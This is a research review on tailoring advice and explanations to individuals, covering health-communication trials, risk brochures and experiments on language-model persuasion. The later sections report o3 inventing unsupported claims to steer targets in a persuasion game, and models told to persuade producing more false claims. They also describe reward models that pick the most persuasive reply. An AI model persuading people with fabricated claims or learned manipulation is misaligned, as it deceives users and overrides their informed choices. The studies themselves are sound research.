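But people may follow some recommendations more readily than others, and this can change the best advice even for a single choice. Suppose running would do a patient 10 units of good and walking 7. If 20% of such patients would start running on their doctor's advice and 60% would start walking, recommending running gives an average benefit of 2 units and recommending walking gives 4.2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their method to cases like this one.

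The planner needs to know only what the driver usually does and how often she follows instructions, not why. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best advice is the same whether people ignore instructions at random or at the worst possible moments. If the planner knows only that the driver follows between 70% and 90% of instructions, it can protect against the worst case by planning for 70%. Similarly, a prosecutor who is unsure how sceptical the judge is can design his investigation for a sceptical one.

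In simulations, people's usual habits mattered a great deal. One modeled drug dosing for patients whose health changes over time. Advice that assumed perfect obedience lost up to 6.5% of the achievable benefit when doctors' habit was always to give a low dose, but almost nothing when their habit was always to give a high dose. The exact rate of obedience didn't always matter, since in the low-dose case that advice was still the best as long as doctors followed at least 82% of it.

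These calculations use invented patients, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite a field result. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm recommended a box for each order, and workers often chose another. Other researchers changed the recommendation for orders on which workers were likely to overrule it. Workers then overruled the algorithm 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Workers had sometimes been right to overrule it, because they knew they could fold or squash an item that the algorithm treated as rigid. An adviser that treats every departure from its advice as a mistake will miss such knowledge.

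Advice of this kind, unlike exaggerated confidence, can still work when the adviser explains it fully. A doctor can say, "Running would do you more good, but I suggest walking, because more people keep it up." The planner can tell a driver that the short cut is faster but has a turning that drivers often miss. A driver who has been warned will look out for the turning, so the short cut may then be the better advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mostly treat the rate at which people follow advice as fixed, and they think a model in which the rate depended on the advice would be too hard to solve for complex decisions. A human adviser may find it easier to ask "Do you think you'd keep that up?" than to estimate a fixed rate or model how it changes.

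### Fitting the explanation to the person's traits

All of these experiments used a model of people in general. Explanations could also be tailored to traits such as age, caution or curiosity, but Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, doubted that such traits matter much. They asked 149 people to check an AI that flagged offensive comments. For each comment, the AI highlighted the ten words that had most affected its decision and showed how much each one counted.

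The researchers recorded each participant's age, gender, previous experience with AI and scores on five personality traits. They compared these with how much people used the explanations, how well they thought they understood them, how well they actually understood them, and how much they trusted the system. Only age and openness to new experience were related to actual understanding, and there were very few other relationships. With eight characteristics and four outcomes, one or two relationships could pass the usual statistical threshold by chance. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that researchers should question efforts to tailor explanations to fine-grained traits.

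Their result is less direct evidence against tailoring than it seems, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. If young and old people both understand 60% of a chart, age looks irrelevant. But a written explanation might raise understanding to 75% among the old and lower it to 50% among the young, in which case fitting the format to age would help. Age can also matter without giving the designer a reason to tailor, if older people understand less than younger people from every format but both groups do best with the same one.

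The task may also have been too simple for personality to make much difference. In one comment, the word "bastard" had a weight of 0.83 and the next most important word 0.03. Most people can probably understand that explanation whatever their personality. With 149 participants, the study could also have missed weak relationships.

The exercise experiment is a better test because it compared several kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues measured how willing participants were to consider views that conflicted with their own. Among the more open-minded half, the predicted-answer group got 52% right on the final questions and the full-list group got 40%. Among the less open-minded half, the figures were 42% and 38%. So open-mindedness seems to affect how much people gain from a comparison, and the average result combines a 12-point gain for the more open-minded half with a 4-point gain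 for the other. A second trait, how much people enjoy thinking hard, made no clear difference.

Even so, a designer who knew every participant's open-mindedness would have had no reason to treat them differently, because the comparison with a predicted answer had the best average in both the more and the less open-minded halves. A profile (degree 3) would have helped only if the experiment had included an explanation that worked better than the comparison for the less open-minded. The radiologists' characteristics were no more useful for predicting who would gain from the AI.

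Traits are only one kind of information about a person, and perhaps not the most relevant. Two people of the same age and temperament can make different mistakes about exercise because one thinks pilates is only stretching and the other thinks swimming builds no muscle. Buçinca and colleagues found that the 20 people whose answers they used to build their human model often disagreed about the same character, and they suspect that a model of each individual's reasoning would teach more than a model of the average. They could test this with a small change to their experiment. Participants answered five questions before seeing any advice, so a program could use those answers to predict each person's next mistake, then show half the participants this personal prediction and the other half the average model's prediction.

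## Trials of tailored messages in health and risk communication

Health researchers were comparing tailored advice with standard leaflets long before chatbots existed. Their trials often follow people for months and record whether they exercise more or get tested for cancer. The experiments on explanations and confidence scores did not do this.

### How a tailored letter works

Suppose a clinic wants its patients to walk more. It sends each patient five questions, such as how much they walk now and what stops them from walking more, with four possible answers to each. A writer prepares one paragraph for each answer, 20 in all, and a program prints the five that match. For example, patients who say they have no time might get the paragraph about ten-minute walks. The program can produce 1,024 different letters (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4). In a trial, researchers send these letters to some patients,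 chosen at random, and the same general leaflet to the rest.

*Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) divides tailoring into personalisation, feedback and content matching. In a letter from a clinic, personalisation might be putting the patient's name at the top, feedback might be telling her that she walks less than she did in spring, and content matching would be choosing the paragraphs to suit her.

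The patient supplies the facts, so this is degree 2, but the rule writers also had to guess what would motivate a person who gives a particular answer. Programs often ask about a person's "stage of change", meaning how ready she is to change a habit. According to *Efficacy of tailored-print interventions to promote physical activity*, using the answer to decide what to emphasise seems to work better than using it to decide who should hear about exercise at all. Feedback also seems to work better when it tracks a person's own progress than when it compares her with official guidelines. Researchers still know little about which parts of tailoring matter, a gap they call the "black box of tailoring".

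### Tailored compared with what?

Recent reviews give tailoring only lukewarm support. *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions* (2025) covers digital programs that keep adjusting their advice to people with chronic diseases. Many users improved, but it was unclear whether they improved more than the control groups. People who join an exercise trial may become more active whatever the researchers send them, so improvement in the tailored group alone is weak evidence that tailoring works. In *Effectiveness of a tailored communication intervention to improve physical activity*, a twelve-month trial with high blood pressure patients, those who received tailored leaflets became more active, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

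*Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (2023) pooled 18 studies of people with or at risk of long-term illnesses. Tailored advice increased physical activity by 0.29 standard deviations compared with no information, and by 0.16 compared with general information. The average person who received tailored advice was therefore more active than about 61% of people who received no information and about 56% of those who received general information. Both figures would be 50% if tailoring had no effect.

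An older tally in *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* shows the same pattern. Tailored messages did significantly better in all six trials where the control group received no message or one on another subject, but in only one of the six where it received a general message about exercise. Counting significant results can understate effects in small trials, though, and the results in four of those last six at least leaned towards tailoring.

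*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007), a much larger synthesis, pooled 57 studies of printed material with 58,454 people. The average effect on behaviour was a correlation of r = 0.074. If half the people in a trial change their behaviour, about 54 in 100 change with the tailored material and 46 in 100 without it. The size of the effect depended on the comparison group, so the gain over a good general leaflet may well be smaller.

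Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi pooled 88 studies of computer-tailored advice in 2010. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* reports their result for breast screening: 56% of women who received tailored advice kept up regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the control groups. A health service that writes to 100,000 women might reasonably pay for questionnaires and rules to get 6,000 more of them to keep up regular mammograms. But these figures measure uptake, and they don't show whether the extra 6,000 women understood what they were choosing.

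### Motives, relevance and attention

Tailored letters may work partly because people read them. *Characterizing Periodic Messaging Interventions Across Health Behaviors and Media* describes a trial in which tailored material about fruit and vegetables did no better than standard material when people got one mailing, but did better when they got four. People were also more likely to read and remember the tailored version. In another trial, people read more of their letters when the letters were tailored than when they were generic. Getting people to read more is a benefit even if the letter shows no insight into the reader's mind, since Anna's mistake over the two medicines came from reading too little.

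Advertising provides similar evidence. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, pooled 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements generally persuaded people better than generic ones. According to MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, the whole gain came from people's sense that the message was relevant to them. Advertisers can create that sense without knowing much about a person's beliefs, for instance by mentioning her town.

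The case for modelling a reader's psychology in more depth rests on experiments that match messages to people's motives. For example, a charity recruiting volunteers might tell sociable people about the contacts they will make and altruistic people about the good they will do. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 such experiments, with 206,482 participants, in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*. The average effect was r = 0.20, or about 60 people in 100 against 40, using the same conversion as before. Reviews of other kinds of matching, such as by age or by beliefs about risk, had usually found effects below 0.10.

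The average includes comparisons with messages that conflicted with the reader's motives. Tailored messages had an effect of 0.30 in those comparisons and 0.17 against generic messages. The 0.17 figure is more relevant to an adviser deciding whether to tailor, because she would otherwise send a generic message.

The experiments also allow a rare comparison between degrees 2 and 3. The effect was 0.17 when researchers asked people directly about their motives and 0.14 when they inferred the motives from something else, such as guessing a person's values from her nationality. That difference could be chance. The effect was largest, 0.22, when the researchers had created the motive themselves. For example, if someone has just spent five minutes writing about her children's safety, an advertisement about safety will fit her current concerns, and the advertiser needn't know anything else about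 her.

Almost two thirds of the studies used students. The average effect was below 0.10 for patients with a diagnosed condition, and effects were also smaller for health than for shopping. Results varied so much that a new tailored campaign could easily do no better than the plain message, or even do worse. Using language models to tailor messages to personality has also had inconsistent results. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) found in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* that common stereotypes about the topic affected how well a message worked, whatever the reader's personality. Personalisation has also added little in politics.

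### A risk figure of one's own

Tailoring looks much better when trials measure whether people make an informed choice. *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes* defines an informed choice as one that is based on the best current evidence and reflects the person's own values. Declining a test can therefore be an informed choice.

*Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests* (Edwards, Naik and colleagues, 2021) is a review of 41 trials with 28,700 people for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. The trials compared giving people information based on their own risk of a disease with giving them general information. In the three trials that measured informed choice, 45.2% of the people given personal risk information made an informed choice, compared with 20.2% of those given general information.

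Uptake of the test rose only slightly. The odds of having it were 1.15 times as high for people given a personal risk score or category (95% interval 1.02 to 1.29). If 50 people in 100 would have had the test after receiving general information, about 53 would have had it after receiving their own score or category. The review rated this evidence as low quality. Knowledge rose in all nine trials that measured it, and there was no clear effect on anxiety. A service that judged the information only by attendance would therefore have missed most of its benefit.

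The 45.2% figure comes from only three trials, whose results differed, and most of the evidence in the review concerns breast and bowel screening. Information about personal risk was only one part of what people in the three trials received, so the other parts may have caused some of the gain. More than half of the people who received this information still did not make an informed choice.

Personal risk figures can also lower demand for a test. *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour* describes a trial in which women having a cervical smear test received ten minutes of counselling that included their own risk of cervical cancer. Their odds of wanting the next test within a year were about half those of women who received usual care. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review, summarised in Skyscape's *Personalised Risk Communication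 for Informed Decision Making About Taking Screening Tests*, found that people given calculated risk figures were, if anything, less likely to have the test (odds ratio 0.82), but that could have been chance, and the larger update found a small increase.

Whether a rise or a fall in screening attendance is good news depends on the aim of the information. *How is cervical cancer screening information communicated in UK websites?* cites British guidance that screening information should not persuade people to attend, and should make clear that the service will support either choice.

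The information that made the difference in these trials was mostly facts such as age and family history, which are used to estimate the risk of cancer or stroke, rather than anything psychological. *The impact of hypothetical PErsonalised Risk Information on informed choice* (Digby, O'Carroll and colleagues, 2020) describes leaflets about bowel cancer with risks of 1 in 40, 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 3,500, based on how much blood a laboratory finds in a stool sample. A leaflet that gave everyone the average would mislead almost every reader. Someone at 1 in 40 and someone at 1 in 3,500 could have the same worries and values and still sensibly disagree about whether to have a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

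### One brochure for everybody

A writer who can't tailor a letter to each reader can still find out what people believe before writing one. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental models approach for this purpose and describe it in *Risk Communication*. Researchers first draw a diagram of what experts know about a danger, with arrows from each cause to its effects. They then interview ordinary people about it and compare their accounts with the diagram. Next, they give a questionnaire to more people to find out how common each mistaken belief is. Finally, they write a brochure to correct the mistakes and fill the gaps, and test it on readers.

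Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, was one of the main examples. Testing kits are fairly cheap, but few people use them, even when they are free. Many people have heard of radon but confuse it with carbon monoxide, so they might assume that their carbon monoxide alarm will warn them about it.

The interviews usually turn up more mistakes than a short brochure can correct, so the writer has to choose which to address (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012, *Development and Evaluation of Communications*). Suppose 60% of people wrongly think radon comes from power stations and 40% wrongly think their carbon monoxide alarm detects it. The second belief is rarer but matters more, because it stops people from buying a test kit. The writer needs to know how many people hold each belief and how it affects what they do, which is degree 1.

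Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, used the approach to produce two radon brochures. Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, then compared three radon brochures by having readers think aloud as they read, solve problems, and take a true-false test that let them say how sure they were. The test could distinguish a reader who doesn't know whether a carbon monoxide alarm detects radon from one who is certain that it does and so won't buy a radon test kit.

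Which brochure works best can depend on the measure used. In a separate comparison of radon brochures with homeowners, one that used gentle persuasion and few numbers raised quiz scores most. Two brochures with more numbers were better at matching people's perceived risk to their actual risk. A brochure that gave firm orders and the US Environmental Protection Agency's brochure both made homeowners less likely to want more information. A health service might see that result as a success or a failure, depending on whether it wanted readers to feel informed or to keep asking questions.

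### What changes a believer's mind

A brochure works best when its readers hold the same few mistaken beliefs. Conspiracy theories are harder to address this way, because two people who believe the same theory may have different reasons. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which a chatbot discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. On average, participants' belief fell by an unusually large amount, and the effect lasted at least two months. The dialogues combined facts, politeness, personal attention and a machine that might seem neutral, so it was unclear which of these had changed people's minds.

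In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed components of a conversation with GPT-4 one at a time. American adults named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained what persuaded them. A language model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with GPT-4. The first study analysed 1,290 people, whose average rating before the discussion was 82.

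| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. In that version, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and feelings. It usually acknowledged the believer's emotions and asked her to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The AI that only informed people was much less warm than the original but changed their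 minds just as much.

In the second study, with GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message that responded to the participant's own reasons. It fell by only 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. The single message produced an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with an interval of 58% to 101%, so dialogue may add something but isn't necessary for most of the effect.

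Across three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale added about two points to the fall in belief, but belief still fell by more than 10 points among people with low trust. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited facts and logic that responded to what they had said.

The first study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points or so, more than half the original effect, so rapport or length could still matter somewhat. An instruction to avoid evidence also removes several things at once, including sources, precision and logical argument. Costello and colleagues therefore have good grounds to say that evidence and argument are necessary for a large effect, but they can't say which kind of fact produces it.

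The experiments didn't test whether the facts had to be personal. In every version, the AI had the participant's stated reasons, which is degree 2. No group read a well-written general page on the theory they had named. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, which a general page could easily mention. Such a page would be much less likely to cover an unusual reason. So the experiments show that the AI did not need to win people over emotionally, but they don't show how much it gained by asking what they believed.

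### Chatbots against official leaflets

Trials of health chatbots could answer that question, but few have compared the chatbots with good general information. *Enhancing patient knowledge and behaviour through digital health communication*, a 2026 review, could pool only 12 of its 30 studies, most of them tests of phone apps and websites. The best comparison so far concerns the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and throat cancers.

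Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK whose children had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure. On average, the parents put the chance of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100. One group received nothing. Another spent at least three minutes reading 600 to 700 words of information from their own government. Two groups spent at least three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that was instructed to encourage vaccination and given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One chatbot wrote in its usual style, and the other wrote in a chatty style with no more than three sentences at a time.

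| Group | Effect on intention straight afterwards (d) | Effect after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Official information | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, chatty style | 0.33 | No clear effect |

Both chatbots made parents more willing to vaccinate than if they had received nothing. But the official information did at least as well at first, and only its effect was still detectable after 45 days. Parents found the chatbot in its usual style more empathetic than the leaflet, but it was no more effective. In the conversations, appeals to outside authority and the benefit to others were associated with higher intentions to vaccinate, and personal, empathetic messages with lower ones, though the chatbots may have responded to reluctant parents with more sympathy.

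More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. Of those who started the second survey, 39 with one chatbot and 33 with the other left before answering the main question, compared with 9 who had the leaflet and 11 who had nothing. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. If the parents who left were more reluctant than the others in ways the survey didn't record, the chatbots' effect could be smaller than estimated.

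Knowing each parent's main worry probably gave the chatbot little advantage over a leaflet because the worries were common ones. Sehgal and colleagues could list 13 common reasons for not vaccinating, and the writers of official information have had years to learn them. Conspiracy theories vary more, so a chatbot has more to add. But the two sets of experiments also measured different things, since believing that a vaccine is safe is only part of deciding to get one.

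Chatbots did better in other trials. In an American trial, parents who used one based on GPT-4 became more willing to vaccinate than parents who read an official brochure, but they also spent much longer on it. In a Chinese trial, parents who could consult a chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccination than parents who received nothing. This shows that the chatbot was useful, but not that it was better than a leaflet.

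In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, neither the leaflet nor the chatbots increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. The trial was slightly smaller than planned, and 45 days may not be long enough to arrange an appointment. A chatbot for bowel cancer screening also had a limited effect, making people more willing to do a stool test but not to have a colonoscopy, which takes far more time and trouble.

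## Persuasion experiments: does steering people need a model of them?

A health service usually wants people to do something that is good for them, but a persuader may want something else. The prosecutor could steer the judge only if he knew what she believed, while the salesman who reached Anna first needed to know almost nothing about her. Withholding a model of the person from an adviser could protect people well if most persuaders are like the prosecutor, but it would do little if most are like the salesman.

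In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared people with OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They used a game in which a persuader has to talk someone into a particular choice.

### A game with three proposals

The two players discuss three proposals on a subject such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader sees all nine effects and wants the other player, the target, to choose one particular proposal. The target sees only five of the effects and has its own preferences. They exchange messages, and then the target chooses.

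In this invented round, the target values safety, speed and trust equally. A proposal scores +1 for each one it raises and −1 for each one it lowers. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score on what the target sees | Score after two more facts | Score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 (unseen) | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unseen) | +1 (unseen) | 0 | 0 | +2 |
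| C | −1 (unseen) | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the target prefers C. If the persuader says that A speeds up development and that C makes the models less safe, the target will choose A. Either fact alone produces only a tie. But if the persuader also mentions the two good things about B, the target will choose B. He therefore has to state two of the four missing facts and withhold the other two.

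An honest adviser would have a much easier job, because she could state all four missing facts without knowing what the target liked or already knew. The target would then choose B, its own best option. If it disliked public trust, the same four facts would lead it to A, which would then score +3. This illustrates Blackwell's theorem, and nine facts are few enough that limited attention hardly matters. In this game, a persuader needs a model of the target only to lead it away from its own best choice.

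The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader sees the target's likes and dislikes and the facts it already has. In the hidden version, he has to find them out by asking. Saying a lot is no substitute for asking, because every extra fact may be one he should have kept back. Moore and colleagues calculated that a persuader who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating himself, wins with probability

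(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then picking both helpful ones. The result is highest at six facts, where it is only 7.5%.

### Winning against a bot and against people

The researchers ran three experiments with the game. In the first, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, people played the target with likes and dislikes the researchers assigned them. In the third, people acted on their own views. The table shows how often the persuader won.

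| Target | Beliefs | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People in assigned roles | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People in assigned roles | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own views | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot with hidden beliefs, o3 did no better than chance. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. In one game, o3 sent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust before it asked whether the bot wanted either. The bot disliked both. o3 then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was three times as large as its other effects, although the game didn't specify the size of any effect.

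When the target's beliefs were revealed, o3 was far better than people at working out what to disclose, so it seems to have failed mainly at finding out what the target thought. An earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, suggests the same about o1-preview, an older OpenAI model. When beliefs were hidden, o1-preview normally won about 20% of games. It won 60% after seeing an example of a well-played game, and 80% when it could only choose between asking and disclosing at each turn. Each test had only 20 games, but the effect is large. A hint that it might ask about preferences was not enough. Anyone who wanted a more persuasive model could give it such an example, so a model's failure to ask questions gives people little protection from being persuaded.

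Moore and colleagues believe that people understand beliefs and wants as causes of behaviour, whereas o3 relies on learned associations. They acknowledge that o3 may instead be bad at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of what it has learned, or that it may depend on the other player being more helpful than the bot was. The bot also relied on another language model to interpret messages, and that model missed 8 of the 34 messages that disclosed a fact in a check of 74. People weren't especially good at the game either. They did no better when they could see the target's beliefs, perhaps because many didn't fully understand the instructions.

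o3 did much better once people took the bot's place. Yet with hidden beliefs it asked fewer than one question every two games. The researchers worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts, and o3 would have won only 2% of those games instead of 51%. Human persuaders would also have won only 2%.

Ties explain some of the difference. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, while a person might switch to please the persuader. People also volunteered what they wanted. They rarely made bad choices given the facts they had, and in 19% of games their choice was better for them than the bot's would have been. But they seldom chose their best option. The researchers paid targets a dollar each time they chose the best proposal for their assigned role, and the average target earned nine cents.

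o3 also brought in claims that were not part of the game. One target favoured a school lunch plan because it gave pupils plenty of choice. o3 replied that the extra options would waste 15% to 20% of the food and that studies show children pick less healthy items when they have too many. The game said nothing about waste or health. The target wavered, then accepted o3's plan. A rational bot would have ignored all of this.

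The researchers excluded more than half of the second experiment's 413 games, 47 because they were unfinished and 182 because the target's first choice didn't match the assigned role. That left between 35 and 62 games in each group, and o3's 17-point lead over human persuaders when beliefs were hidden could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The evidence for its lead when beliefs were revealed is stronger.

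In the third experiment, a survey recorded targets' actual preferences, and persuaders in the revealed version saw the answers. o3 won 17 of 18 games in that version. But the researchers had excluded about three quarters of o3's completed games because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. With those games included, o3 still clearly outperformed human persuaders, but its gain from seeing the target's views was no longer statistically significant.

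Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeds by flooding people with information, but their own check gives little support for this. In the second experiment, after controlling for the persuader and the version of the game, longer messages were associated with less success, and stating more of the game's facts was not clearly associated with success.

o3 didn't persuade these people without any human model. It read what they wrote, which is degree 2, and it had presumably learned from its training text which arguments most people find convincing, which is degree 1. The hidden version only withheld a ready-made profile. So the experiments show that a persuader can do well without a profile, but not that a profile is useless to one.

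Moore and colleagues tested only the April 2025 version of o3, so their results don't show how newer models would do at the game. They cite work from as late as 2026 in which language models gave inconsistent answers to slightly altered theory-of-mind tests. But in those tests, a model has to predict what a character in a story will do, and it could do that poorly and still be persuasive.

### What a profile adds

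Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much personal information helps a persuader. They asked 76,977 British adults to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, the conversations shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

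The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In one, they put the participant's first rating and their reasons for it into the model's instructions. In another, they trained a model on persuasive conversations that included nine further details, such as age, education and political party.

The third used a *reward model*, a program that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. In the personalised version, the reward model also had the participant's details.

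Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across all three methods (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect. No method added more than one point, and other changes had larger effects.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with telling it only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
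| Reward model with open models, which anyone can download | 2.32 |
| Reward model with commercial models such as GPT-4o | 0.63 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |

The reward model is a model of people, because it predicts how words will change their beliefs. Using it was one of the most effective changes for open models, though it had little to do with knowing the individual. Training a chatbot to choose the wording that changes the most minds is therefore a more powerful tool than giving it personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately trained their models to be persuasive, but a chatbot can also learn to manipulate people in training without anyone intending it.

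Two methods that involve paying close attention to the listener did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. In *deep canvassing*, the model draws out the person's views before arguing. In *moral reframing*, it presents the position in terms of the person's moral values. A more skilful persuader might still use these methods well.

In the conversations without personalisation, the model could still respond to what each person wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of adding a profile to a conversation, not of tailoring a fixed text. Such responses may explain part of the advantage of conversation over a 200-word message, but a conversation also contains much more information.

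Information seems to have mattered most. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for about 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain because the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

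### More facts, more of them false

The extra facts were often wrong. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5, probably a much larger model, showed the same drop in accuracy in two studies. The reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points.

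The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When one model was told to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model producing 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. People who talked to the most persuasive combinations received an average of 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. Removing their personal details from the system would not have prevented these errors.

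The results are less reassuring than they may seem, because people can seldom check a chatbot's facts while talking to it. A chatbot that persuades with facts resembles the rational persuader philosophers describe, and in some conversations it may be one. But the woman with atrial fibrillation could not tell whether a claim about bleeding rates was accurate, however carefully she reasoned about it.

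### Debates with personal data

Personal data seemed to help much more in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. In short online debates, 900 Americans each faced either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate topic on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

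When GPT-4 had the data, the odds of ending with higher agreement were 81% higher (95% interval 26% to 161%) than with a human opponent who had no data. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Without the data, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people. People who received the same data did not clearly benefit from it, just as seeing the target's beliefs had not helped human players against the rational bot.

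These results differ from the half-point gain in the British study partly because the studies made different comparisons. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with a profile to people without one, so it combines the effect of the profile with any advantage GPT-4 already had. The 0.43-point figure compares models with and without personal information. GPT-4's clear lead with the data and unclear lead without it don't show that the data made the difference, since the lead without it may have been real but too small for the study to detect.

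The debates were also more rigid. Each side had a set time for its opening, rebuttal and conclusion, so GPT-4 had only a few chances to learn about its opponent during the debate. Knowing six facts in advance may help more there than in a free conversation of seven turns, in which people can say what bothers them. The models in the British study also often received instructions to argue in a particular style, including with as much evidence as possible, which may leave less for a profile to add. Nobody has varied the format and the data together, so this explanation is a guess.

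The studies also differ in size. Salvi and colleagues divided 900 people among 12 conditions, and their interval is wide enough to include a modest effect. The British study had tens of thousands of participants, enough to measure a gain of half a point easily, so it would be unlikely to miss one of five points. Its result is therefore the better estimate for political conversations in which a chatbot can already talk freely, though it doesn't rule out larger gains for short messages or for particular groups.

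### Champions, canvassers and the number of claims

Skilled people might still have an advantage that crowd workers lack, such as judging what a particular listener needs to hear. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this with 18,978 conversations and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information. In the first three of their four studies, listeners rated a British policy before and after talking with the AI or a person, without being told which. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

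| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. No individual human persuader had an estimate higher than the AI's average.

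The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The gap in persuasiveness closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The AI and the coached debaters were then equally persuasive (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

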